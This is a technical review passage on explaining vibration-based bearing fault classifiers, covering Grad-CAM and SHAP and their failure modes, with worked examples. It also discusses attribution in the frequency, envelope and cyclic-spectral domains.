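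The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that the faithfulness of CAM methods varied from one network to another, though Score-CAM did better than most. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that develop or analyse such methods. They list saturation, low resolution and uncertain faithfulness as the recurring gaps in the Grad-CAM family, and complain that researchers measure faithfulness with different protocols. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), a new variant, deletes the faintest values from gradient-based maps before combining them with maps from gradient-free methods. This makes the maps tidier, but in the four-position example it would not remove the false peak, which is the brightest value on the map.

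*Soft-CAM* (2025), written for medical images, argues that post-hoc maps may not reflect a model's true reasoning and proposes convolutional networks that produce their own explanations. A simpler option for fault diagnosis is a classifier with a single dense layer after its last convolution. HiResCAM already gives an exact map for that convolutional layer, and the dense layer can still have position-specific weights for the spectrum.

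## How does SHAP work, and when does it credit the wrong feature?

Grad-CAM's errors come from how it combines gradients inside a network. The general form of SHAP needs no gradients. It replaces some of a recording's features with background data and uses only the classifier's outputs on these altered copies. The most common version of SHAP gives a score of exactly zero to any feature that never affects the output, so it cannot make the blind-zone error described in the last section. SHAP can still go wrong because the altered copies may not resemble anything a real machine would produce, or because the scores may measure something other than what the engineer wants to know.

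### Dividing a prediction among the features

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. That amount depends on the order, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. For player i in a game with d players, the Shapley value is

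φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain player i. Each group has |S| members and earns the payoff v(S) by itself. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i.

This is the only rule that has all four properties set out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). It divides the whole total among the players. Two players who always add the same amount receive equal shares, and a player who never adds anything receives nothing. A player's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of that player's shares in each game.

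SHAP treats the features of a recording as the players and the classifier's output, such as its score for an outer-race fault, as the payoff. The classifier can't run with features missing, so SHAP has to define the output when only the features in S are known. The usual definition is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Features in S keep the values they have in the recording x. The rest take their values from a recording in the background data, and v(S) is the average output over the background recordings. With this definition, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) states:

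φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

If a classifier gives a recording a fault score of 0.9, and its average score on the background data is 0.3, SHAP divides the difference of 0.6 among the features. A chart of the features' scores is easy to read because they add up to 0.6. But that isn't evidence that the scores are faithful to the classifier, because there are infinitely many ways to divide 0.6.

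An exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of features, and d features form 2^d groups. Ten hand-made features form 1,024 groups, and twenty form more than a million, each of which needs its own average over the background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about twenty features. Vibration inputs often have several thousand points (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*). For the 3,000-sample segments that Decker and colleagues used, the number of groups has 904 digits.

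SHAP software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of orders or groups. Permutation sampling draws some random orders, adds the features one by one in each order, and averages how much each feature raises the output. KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that introduced SHAP, runs the classifier on a random selection of groups and fits a linear model to the outputs. It weights the groups so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the fit covered every group. Engineers can also reduce d by giving one score to each patch of neighbouring samples. Chen, Dong and colleagues combine such patches with SHEP, a faster approximation to SHAP.

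### Two features that always move together

Suppose a classifier receives two features, RMS and peak level, that always rise and fall together by the same amount. Its fault score is the RMS value and does not depend on peak level. When both features are 4 units above their means, the score is 4 above average, and SHAP has to divide this 4 between them.

The answer depends on how SHAP fills in RMS when only the peak level is known. The definition above draws RMS from the background data regardless of the peak level, so the average output stays at the mean. Researchers call this version interventional (or marginal) because it sets feature values without considering how the features are related. The conditional version draws the missing features only from recordings that match the known feature values, so v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. A peak level 4 above its mean then implies an RMS 4 above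 its mean.

| Features known | Average output above the mean, interventional | Average output above the mean, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| RMS only | 4 | 4 |
| Peak level only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In the interventional version, RMS adds 4 whether it comes first or second, and peak level adds nothing, so RMS scores 4 and peak level scores 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 2.

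Sarpong and Commey describe the two versions as measuring different things. An interventional score measures how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a background value. From the scores (4, 0), an engineer can conclude that the peak-level reading could fail without affecting the alarm. A conditional score measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns a feature's value. The scores (2, 2) correctly reflect that anyone who knows the peak level can predict the alarm, even though the model never reads the peak level. The interventional score is the faithful one for finding out what the model used.

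The distinction is easy to miss because both versions are called SHAP. According to Kumar and colleagues, KernelSHAP was conceived as a conditional method, but its algorithm assumes that features are independent and so computes the interventional version. The most commonly used software packages also compute the interventional version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), while TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, can compute either.

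Correlated features cause problems for both versions. Suppose the engineer adds peak-to-peak amplitude, which also moves in step with RMS, to the list of features. The conditional score for RMS falls from 2 to 1.33, the same score the other features get, even though the model still uses only RMS. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a copied variable, and conclude that a feature's apparent importance depends on which other features the modeller chooses to consider.

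The interventional scores stay at (4, 0, 0), but they depend on which model training happens to produce. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares a model that uses one of two identical features with a model that averages them. The two models make the same prediction on every real input, so they are equally accurate. If the features were RMS and peak level, the interventional scores would be (4, 0) for the first model and (2, 2) for the second. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but an engineer can't use either to learn whether RMS or peak level is the better sign of bearing damage. Hand-made vibration features often overlap this much.

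### Inputs that no machine produces

The interventional version depends on how the classifier responds to mixtures of recordings. Let x1 be 1 if there is high energy in the resonance band and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 if the envelope spectrum has a peak at BPFO. In the data the two are always equal. Half the recordings are healthy, with (0, 0), and half have an outer-race fault, with (1, 1). The classifier's fault score is

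f = x1 + c · x1 · (1 − x2)

where c is a constant that training has fixed. The term with c matters only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, which never happens in the data.

| Input (x1, x2) | In the data? | Output if c = 0 | Output if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0 | 0 |

SHAP scores the two models differently, even though no accuracy test on real recordings can distinguish them. For the faulty recording (1, 1), both models have an average output of 0.5 with nothing known or with only x2 known, and 1 with both known. They differ when only x1 is known. SHAP then draws x2 from the background data, where it is 0 half the time, so the average output is 1 if c = 0 and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 if c = 4. For c = 0, the scores for (x1, x2) are (0.5, 0). For c = 4, x1 adds 2.5 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, while x2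 adds 0 if first and −2 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of (1.5, −1).

On every real recording, the BPFO peak goes with a higher output, but an engineer who saw its score of −1 would conclude that it had counted against the fault alarm. The negative score comes entirely from (1, 0), an off-distribution input that SHAP made by combining the resonance energy of a faulty recording with the envelope spectrum of a healthy one.

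The score still matches the formula, since changing x2 from 1 to 0 and leaving x1 alone would raise the output. It could even be a useful warning if such cases do occur and the data set just lacks them. For instance, an inner-race fault can raise the resonance energy without a peak at BPFO, and the output of the model with c = 4 would then strongly indicate an outer-race fault. But the score is a misleading explanation of why this recording set off the alarm.

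Mixing real signals produces stranger inputs. If SHAP replaces scattered samples of a raw recording with samples from another recording, it creates sudden jumps between neighbouring values. These jumps spread energy over a wide range of frequencies, much as bearing impacts do. If SHAP mixes a spectrum with a background spectrum recorded at a different shaft speed, the result can contain fault peaks from both speeds. At a shaft speed of 20 Hz, for example, the bearing from the first section has a BPFO of 72 Hz instead of 108 Hz. The classifier was not trained on such inputs, and its outputs on them may be close to arbitrary.

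Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, measured how often such mixtures lead to a wrong explanation, using a task that resembles anomaly detection on a machine. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model trained to detect these outliers found them with 100% accuracy. Only the first five features broke the pattern, so an explanation counted as wrong if those five did not receive the five highest scores. The interventional version was wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. It failed because mixing two normal points often produced an outlier, so the model's outputs on the mixtures were very different from its outputs on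 real data. The conditional version made far fewer errors at every noise level.

The test favours the conditional version somewhat, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their artificial data and could draw the missing features from it. An engineer with bearing recordings would have to estimate that distribution.

Off-distribution inputs also let a model hide its dependence on a feature. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on a protected attribute for real people but behaved differently on the mixtures that KernelSHAP produces, so the explanations looked fair. The same thing can happen by accident in a bearing classifier, though anyone is unlikely to do it on purpose. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks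 made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, yet the interventional score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero in the retrained network. Likewise, a fault classifier that relies on a cooling fan could get a score of zero for the fan's hum if it detects the fan through another feature that accompanies the hum.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

In the example with c, the conditional version never uses the input (1, 0), because every recording with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1. It gives (0.25, 0.25) for both models. Frye and colleagues call such versions on-manifold, after the data manifold, the region of inputs where real data lie. They argue that an explanation should not change when a model changes only where no data exist.

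The conditional version is hard to compute, however. Real recordings seldom share exact values, so there is rarely a second recording from which to draw the missing features. Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation would need a separate probability distribution for each of the 2^d groups of features. Frye and colleagues suggest either training a generative model to fill in missing features or training a network to predict v(S) directly from incomplete inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such a network is harder to train than the classifier itself. Any errors in the extra model also pass into the explanation.

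More fundamentally, the conditional version tends to describe the data instead of the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees a zero score for a feature that has no effect on the output. Frye and colleagues show that as a model becomes more accurate, its conditional scores approach a measure of how well each feature predicts the label. They checked this on survey data with 10 yes-or-no features by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and recording how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional scores of a single model that used all 10 features.

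Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for a scientist studying the data, but it is a drawback for an engineer checking a classifier. In the first section's table, a good model detected outer-race faults from energy in the resonance band, but its explanation wrongly marked the 108 Hz peak. Conditional SHAP would tend to produce this error because the peak and the resonance energy occur together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested versions of SHAP on human analysts in high-stakes settings and found that the conditional version made them significantly more confident but no more accurate.

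Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. Like the interventional version, it sets feature values directly, but it averages only over mixtures accepted by a second classifier, which is trained to recognise realistic inputs. In the example with c, ManifoldShap discards (1, 0) and gives (0.25, 0.25) for both models. Taufiq and colleagues report that it is less sensitive than other on-manifold versions to changes in how the features are distributed.

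In the example of RMS and peak level, ManifoldShap gives about (2, 2), just as the conditional version does. When the peak level is 4 above its mean, the only realistic values of RMS are also about 4 above its mean. ManifoldShap can separate features that are partly correlated, but not features that always move together.

No other version could do better in that extreme case. Consider one model that reads only RMS and another that reads only peak level. They agree on every real recording, so a method that uses only realistic inputs must give them the same scores, but a method that gives zero to unused features must give (4, 0) to one and (0, 4) to the other. No method can meet both requirements, so an engineer has to decide which to give up. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional versions a catch-22. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and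 Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional one for risk management.

### What a Shapley value does not tell the engineer

Kumar and colleagues have further objections that apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. One concerns the property that payments add up across games. Without it, Shapley's rule would not be the only way of dividing the total that satisfies the remaining properties. They quote a game theory textbook that calls this property "not nearly so innocent as the other two". It suits models that add up separate effects. If the fault score is a weighted sum of independent features, the SHAP score of each feature is its weight times its difference from its mean, which is what most engineers would expect.

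SHAP scores are less informative for models that multiply features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with a mean of zero. If one is 10 and the other is 0.1, the output is 1, the average output is 0, and each feature gets a score of 0.5. With d such features, each gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value. Equal division is defensible, since setting either feature to its mean would make the output zero. But an engineer can't tell from the scores that one reading was a hundred times the other.

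A positive score also does not show which way to change a feature. Kumar and colleagues use the model f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, the average output is 0, and the score of x is +2. Raising x further would lower the output, because x = 1 already gives the maximum. In the same way, a large positive score for vibration level doesn't imply that a somewhat lower level would clear the alarm.

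These objections concern how people read the scores, and evidence suggests that people do misread them. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite an experiment by Weerts and colleagues in which SHAP did not measurably help people judge whether predictions were correct.

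### Irrelevant features with non-zero scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that exact Shapley values can give irrelevant features non-zero scores, give relevant features zero, and rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

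*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which SHAP credits the wrong feature. A model with two yes-or-no features outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. For the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output of 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, and SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 0.25, even though changing x2 would not change the output.

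The SHAP value of x1 is zero because its contributions in the two possible orderings, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel. If x1 comes first, learning it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1. If x2 comes first, learning x2 raises the average output to 1.25, and learning x1 then lowers it to 1.

SHAP can rank the irrelevant feature higher even without the assumption that all four inputs are equally likely, which would be unrealistic for a machine. If the background data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers, the interventional scores are 0.25 for the relevant feature and 0.5 for the irrelevant one. The problem is also not limited to features that jump between 0 and 1. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends it to models whose output changes only gradually with the input.

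How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to know. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among the features, and x2 = 1 does raise the expected output when x1 is unknown. The scores are therefore a reasonable account of what moves this output away from the average. They are badly wrong as an account of what made the alarm certain, which is probably what most people looking at an alarm want to know.

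It is less clear how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva say that such cases are not at all uncommon, but they studied classifiers with yes-or-no features. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) built the examples in *The Explanation Game* by choosing the model's outputs in regions that have no bearing on the prediction, to force misleading scores. Raskutti and colleagues accept that a zero score does not prove a feature unused, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. But they say that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown that cancellation is frequent in practice for causal Shapley values, which resemble the interventional kind.

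Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley values but replace the value function, which they blame for the problem. They set v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 if they are not. In the example above, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. Irrelevant features always get a score of 0 under this definition.

Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient takes a lot of computation, because for a complex model it means ruling out every input that might change the prediction. The nuSHAP tool checks only a sample of inputs, so the stated accuracy of its scores (within 0.0015 with 98.5% probability in the nuSHAP experiments) is relative to that sample. If the sample is the training data, two recordings hardly ever have exactly the same RMS, so no sampled recording could show that RMS alone was insufficient, and the same would hold for every other feature.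 The definition therefore allows a tolerance within which two values count as equal, and the scores depend on how wide the engineer makes it.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP tool on 11 data sets, measuring how closely their top-ranked features agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement was 0.84 for a flower data set with four features and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools seems too strong for the smallest data sets. The disagreement also does not show which tool is right, since they compute different quantities.

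Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent defence of SHAP that acknowledges reports of its limitations but points to its wide use, its contribution to discoveries in science and engineering, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their reply seems fair, because although successful use shows that SHAP often gives helpful hints, a citation count doesn't show whether a particular ranking is correct.

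Raskutti and colleagues (September 2026) take neither side, arguing that "irrelevant" has several meanings. A feature may be statistically unrelated to the fault, add nothing to accuracy once the other features are available, have no effect on the model's output, or have no causal effect. A method can only be judged fairly against the meaning it targets. For example, SHAP can give a non-zero score to a sensor that the classifier could lose with no drop in accuracy, because the sensor would help if other sensors were missing.

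### Healthy recordings or all classes?

Every SHAP score compares a recording with the background data, so what the score means depends on the choice of background data. Kumar and colleagues credit Merrick and Taly with the idea that the scores explain why the model gave this output rather than the output it gives for the background recordings.

Suppose a classifier's score for an outer-race fault is half the vibration level plus half the BPFO peak, where each feature is 1 if high and 0 if low. Both features are low in healthy recordings, only the vibration level is high in inner-race recordings, and both are high in outer-race recordings. An outer-race recording therefore scores 1. SHAP divides the credit differently with each of the three backgrounds below.

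| Background data | Question the scores answer | Vibration level | BPFO peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy recordings only | Why does this score differ from a healthy one? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three classes in equal numbers | Why is this score above average? | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Inner-race faults only | Why an outer-race fault and not an inner-race fault? | 0 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same model and recording, and all the scores are faithful. An operator who wants to know why the alarm went off needs the healthy background. A technician who already accepts that the bearing is damaged, and is deciding which part to inspect, gets more from the inner-race background, because it removes the credit for a sign that both faults share. Few people in a factory would want a comparison with the mixture of all classes, which is the background an analyst gets by passing the training data to the software.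 The average output over that mixture need not match the output for any real machine, as Kumar and colleagues point out for averages in general.

The scores also depend on the proportions of healthy and faulty recordings in the background. Laboratory data sets often contain about as many faulty recordings as healthy ones, while machines in service are healthy most of the time. If the background were 90% healthy, with 5% for each fault, the scores in the example would be 0.45 and 0.475, close to the healthy-only row. Two studies could therefore rank the same classifier's features differently because one sampled its background from a balanced data set.

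A healthy background should also match the operating conditions of the recording being explained. Vibration generally rises with shaft speed, so if the healthy recordings come from a slower machine, part of the score for vibration level will reflect the difference in speed rather than the damage. Even with a healthy-only background, SHAP still creates off-distribution inputs because it combines parts of a faulty recording with parts of a healthy one. A classifier trained on complete recordings has not been trained on such mixed signals or spectra.

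### Scores that change from run to run

Because SHAP samples the groups of features, two runs on the same recording can give different scores. In the model with c = 4, the BPFO peak adds either 0 or −2, depending on whether it comes first or second in the order, so its exact score is the average, −1. A score from one random order is therefore always off by 1. Averaging over 100 random orders reduces the typical error to about 0.1.

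Sarpong and Commey give the general rule that the variance of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. The model with c = 0 has no sampling error because each feature adds the same amount in every order. Sampling error comes from interactions between features. It is likely to be larger for a deep network on raw vibration than for a simple model on a few hand-made features, and each extra order also takes more compute for the deep network.

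*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) notes that the background data are a second source of variation. The computation SHAP requires grows in proportion to the number of background recordings, so analysts often use a small subset. In the model with c = 0, the score of x1 for a faulty recording is 1 minus the share of faulty recordings in the background. If an analyst draws 10 recordings at random from a half-faulty data set, that share typically varies by about 0.16 either way, so the score might be 0.4 in one run and 0.6 in the next. With 100 recordings, the variation falls to about 0.05.

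Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP tool's results with exact Shapley values on classifiers small enough for the exact values to be computed. The scores essentially never matched, and the feature rankings almost never did. They calculated the exact values by assuming that all inputs were equally likely, so part of the mismatch may come from the reference data rather than from sampling.

Fixing the software's random seed makes the scores repeatable but no more accurate. An engineer can estimate the error by repeating the calculation with different seeds and different background samples, and should not rely on a ranking that changes between repetitions. Stable scores can still be wrong. For example, in the model with c = 4, more sampling brings the score of the BPFO peak closer to −1.

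## Should a vibration signal be explained in time, in frequency or in another form?

SHAP and similar methods divide credit among features chosen in advance. For a network that reads raw vibration, the obvious features are the individual samples, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from a score for each sample, even when the scores are faithful. Researchers can instead score frequencies or impact rates without retraining the network. These explanations are much easier to read, but computing them requires an extra step that can introduce errors.

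### Why scores on samples say little

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* illustrates the problem using a convolutional network that correctly recognised an outer-race fault. Each input held 16,000 samples, a quarter of a second of vibration. Two attribution methods coloured every sample by its importance, but neither picture contained a pattern that would tell a reader how the network had found the fault.

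Chen and colleagues point out in *SHEP* that scores on samples at best mark the moments of impact. With a BPFO of 108 Hz, impacts arrive every 9.3 ms, or about 593 samples at the 64,000 samples a second used in these recordings. An engineer could work out the fault from clean marks at that spacing. In a noisy recording, the ringing may be no larger than the noise, which makes the marks hard to find.

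Even without noise, sample scores are hard to interpret because a recording mixes its sources. Each pixel in a photograph belongs to one object, since near objects hide those behind them, but each sample in a vibration recording is the sum of the bearing's ringing, the gears and everything else that shakes the casing. A sample's score therefore cannot be assigned to any one source. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, make this point with a network they designed by hand. It separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes frequencies above. Scores on samples rose and fell periodically, for no obvious reason. Scores on frequencies gave all the credit to the 1 Hz component for one class and to the 4 Hz component for the other, which matches the network's design.

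Some studies score each sample of the signal and then take the Fourier transform of the scores. This gives the rate at which the scores repeat, not how much the classifier's output depends on each frequency in the signal.

### Moving the explanation without retraining

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* gives a general construction. Choose a transform T that splits a recording x into two parts: a representation z, which the engineer wants to read, and a remainder r, which holds whatever else it takes to rebuild x. The inverse transform must return x exactly. Then put the inverse in front of the trained classifier f:

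g(z; r) = f(T⁻¹(z, r))

The new model g takes z as input and gives the same output as f, because the inverse rebuilds the same samples before f receives them. SHAP or another method then divides the output of g among the parts of z, while r stays fixed.

For the ordinary spectrum, the Fourier transform X gives each frequency a power and a phase, which records how far that wave is shifted in time. The power becomes z and the phase becomes r:

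z = |X|², r = angle of X, x = F⁻¹(√z · e^(jr))

For the envelope spectrum, the Hilbert transform gives the envelope a(t) and an angle θ(t), which advances at the resonance frequency. The spectrum of the envelope becomes z and the angle becomes r:

z = F(a), r = θ, x = F⁻¹(z) · cos r

This inverse is exact because a(t) cos θ(t) is the recording itself.

The choice of z affects which attribution methods work. In the envelope formula above, z keeps its phases as complex numbers, so the inverse is linear in z and acts as one extra layer at the start of the network, which gradients can pass through. In *SHEP*, Chen and colleagues instead use the power of the envelope spectrum as z, and move the average of the envelope and the phases of its spectrum into the remainder. Rebuilding the signal then requires a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. Chen and colleagues exclude gradient methods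 from their comparison because such transforms can disrupt gradients, whereas SHAP needs only the model's outputs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and Kechris and colleagues extend it to complex numbers so that gradients can still be used.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use the same construction with a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. They then convert the sample scores to frequency scores by dividing each score by its sample's value, correlating the results with a wave of the chosen frequency and phase, and multiplying by that wave's amplitude. A plain Fourier transform of the scores omits the division.

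Grad-CAM's map follows the positions of the last convolutional layer, which still run along the time axis in a network trained on raw vibration. Adding an inverse transform at the input therefore doesn't give a frequency map. To get one, an engineer needs a network trained on spectra or a variant such as frequency-domain Grad-CAM.

### What each domain can show

Engineers call each form of the signal a domain. Chen and colleagues list four domains that researchers have combined with SHAP. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the bearing from the first section, which has a BPFO of 108 Hz and a resonance at 3,000 Hz.

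| Domain | Representation z | Remainder r | How the outer-race fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Power at each frequency | Phase at each frequency | A cluster of lines around 3,000 Hz |
| Envelope | Power at each impact rate | Angle of the resonance, average of the envelope, phases of its spectrum | Peaks at 108 Hz and its multiples |
| Time-frequency | Power at each frequency and moment | Phase at each frequency and moment | Bursts around 3,000 Hz, 9.3 ms apart |
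| Cyclic-spectral | Strength of each pair of carrier frequency and impact rate | Phases from two successive transforms | Peaks at 3,000 Hz paired with 108 Hz and its multiples |

Suppose an inner-race fault in this bearing excites the same resonance as the outer-race fault. A frequency map would show both faults as a band around 3,000 Hz, and they would differ only in the spacing of the lines within it, 162 Hz for the inner race and 108 Hz for the outer. An envelope map would show them as peaks at those two frequencies. But if two identical bearings on one shaft sat in housings that resonated at 3,000 Hz and 5,000 Hz, outer-race faults in both would produce the same 108 Hz envelope peak, and only the carrier frequency would show which bearing to replace.

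A high score for the 3,000 Hz band is also ambiguous. Removing the band's power removes its impacts too, so the score doesn't show whether the classifier used the amount of energy there or the rhythm of the impacts. An engineer needs the envelope domain to check whether it used the rhythm.

A time-frequency map shows both time and frequency but has limited resolution. A 5 ms window is short enough to separate impacts 9.3 ms apart, but it blurs frequencies that are within about 200 Hz of each other. A 50 ms window separates frequencies 20 Hz apart but covers about five impacts. The engineer also has to measure the spacing of the bursts to find the impact rate.

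### Carrier and impact rate together

The cyclic-spectral domain puts the impact rate on an axis of its own. In *CS-SHAP*, Chen and colleagues extend SHAP to this domain. The transform has four steps:

1. Cut the recording into short overlapping windows and take the Fourier transform of each. This gives Z(f, t), where f is the carrier frequency and t is the time.
2. Square the magnitude to get the power at each carrier frequency over time.
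3. For each carrier frequency, take the Fourier transform of that power along the time axis: Z(f, α) = ∫ |Z(f, t)|² e^(−j2παt) dt. Here α is the rate at which the power rises and falls.
4. Use |Z(f, α)|² as z, and store the phases from steps 1 and 3 as r.

The inverse combines z with the stored phases from step 3 to rebuild the power over time, then takes the square root, restores the phases from step 1 and joins the windows. In effect, steps 2 and 3 perform a kind of envelope analysis in every frequency band at once, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the band around the resonance beforehand.

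Chen and colleagues applied CS-SHAP to three data sets, with cases in which two faults shared a carrier or an impact rate. The method suits those cases because it separates faults that share only one coordinate. In the worked example, the outer-race and inner-race faults would be at (3,000 Hz, 108 Hz) and (3,000 Hz, 162 Hz), while the same fault in the two housings would be at (3,000 Hz, 108 Hz) and (5,000 Hz, 108 Hz). Chen and colleagues conclude that scoring carriers and impact rates together makes explanations clearer, more accurate and more consistent with the fault mechanism.

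A test of an explanation is also more informative when the faults share coordinates. If two faults have the same carrier frequency and differ only in impact rate, an accurate classifier must use the rate, so a faithful explanation has to highlight it. If the faults differ in both, the classifier could have learned to use either one.

The simulated data in *SHEP* are of this less informative kind. Every class contained impacts at 50 Hz on a 1,500 Hz carrier. One fault added impacts at 100 Hz on a 2,500 Hz carrier, and the other at 125 Hz on a 3,500 Hz carrier. A convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy. For a recording of the 125 Hz fault, the explanations attributed the prediction to the presence of the 125 Hz component and the absence of the 100 Hz component, and not to the component that all classes shared. This matches how the data were built, and the network must have used something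 that differs between the two faults. But it could have reached the same accuracy from the carriers alone.

### Hybrid signals

When SHAP replaces some of the amplitudes z with background values and leaves the phases r unchanged, the inverse transform combines amplitudes from one recording with phases from another. No machine produced the resulting signal, so this is another source of off-distribution inputs.

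Much of what distinguishes an impact from other vibration is in its phase. A sharp click and a stretch of steady noise can have the same power at every frequency and differ only in phase. In the click, all the waves line up at one instant. If a classifier recognised faults by that alignment, swapping the power spectrum would barely change its output, and the frequency map would be nearly blank even when the diagnosis was confident.

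The envelope domain has a similar problem. Each impact restarts the ringing, so the angle θ(t) tends to jump every 9.3 ms when the outer race is damaged. These jumps are in the remainder, so even if SHAP replaces the whole envelope spectrum with a healthy one, the rebuilt signal will still contain traces of the impacts.

The scores therefore add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on hybrids that share the recording's r, instead of the average prediction on real recordings. The classifier from the last section had a fault score of 0.9 and an average of 0.3 on the background data. If the hybrids averaged 0.7, the scores would add up to 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the missing 0.4 would depend on the remainder. An engineer can calculate both averages, and a large gap between them means that the map leaves out much of the evidence.

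One remedy is to treat the remainder as an extra feature with its own score. Chen and colleagues appear to do this in *SHEP*, since their feature count in the frequency domain is the number of frequency groups plus one. The score shows how much the classifier's output depends on phase as a whole, but not which part of the phase matters. This remedy does not remove the hybrids either.

Some hybrids do not have the features that SHAP assigns to them. Suppose a healthy recording has an envelope that averages 0.3, and a faulty background recording has an envelope component of size 0.8 at 108 Hz. If SHAP takes this component from the background and keeps the average of the healthy recording, the new envelope is 0.3 + 0.8 cos(2π · 108t). This is negative for 38% of each cycle, but an envelope is an amplitude and cannot be negative. The envelope of the signal that reaches the classifier is therefore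 the absolute value of this expression, which has components of about 0.37 at 108 Hz and 0.27 at 216 Hz. SHAP attributes the classifier's response to a component of 0.8 at 108 Hz alone. The cyclic-spectral inverse has a similar problem, because mixing can make the rebuilt power negative before the square root.

As with the mixtures in the last section, the scores correctly describe how g responds, but g matches f on real recordings only when z and r come from the same recording.

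### What the chosen domain leaves out

An explanation can mark only what its domain can represent. The bad classifier from the first section detects the 300 Hz hum of a cooling fan instead of the fault. A steady hum has a constant envelope, so by itself it adds nothing to the envelope spectrum above 0 Hz. If it mixes with a resonance at 3,000 Hz, it creates a beat at 2,700 Hz, far above the range in which engineers look for bearing faults. An envelope map that stopped at 500 Hz would miss the fan, and any small score near 108 Hz would look like the main reason for the alarm. A frequency map would show the hum at 300 Hz.

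Vielhaben and colleagues found that changing the domain can expose a shortcut. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding low-frequency noise to every spoken zero. The network labelled 98% of recordings with this noise as zero, whatever the digit. In the time domain, the main sign of trouble was that the silent start and end of the recording were scored as important. In the frequency domain, the scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

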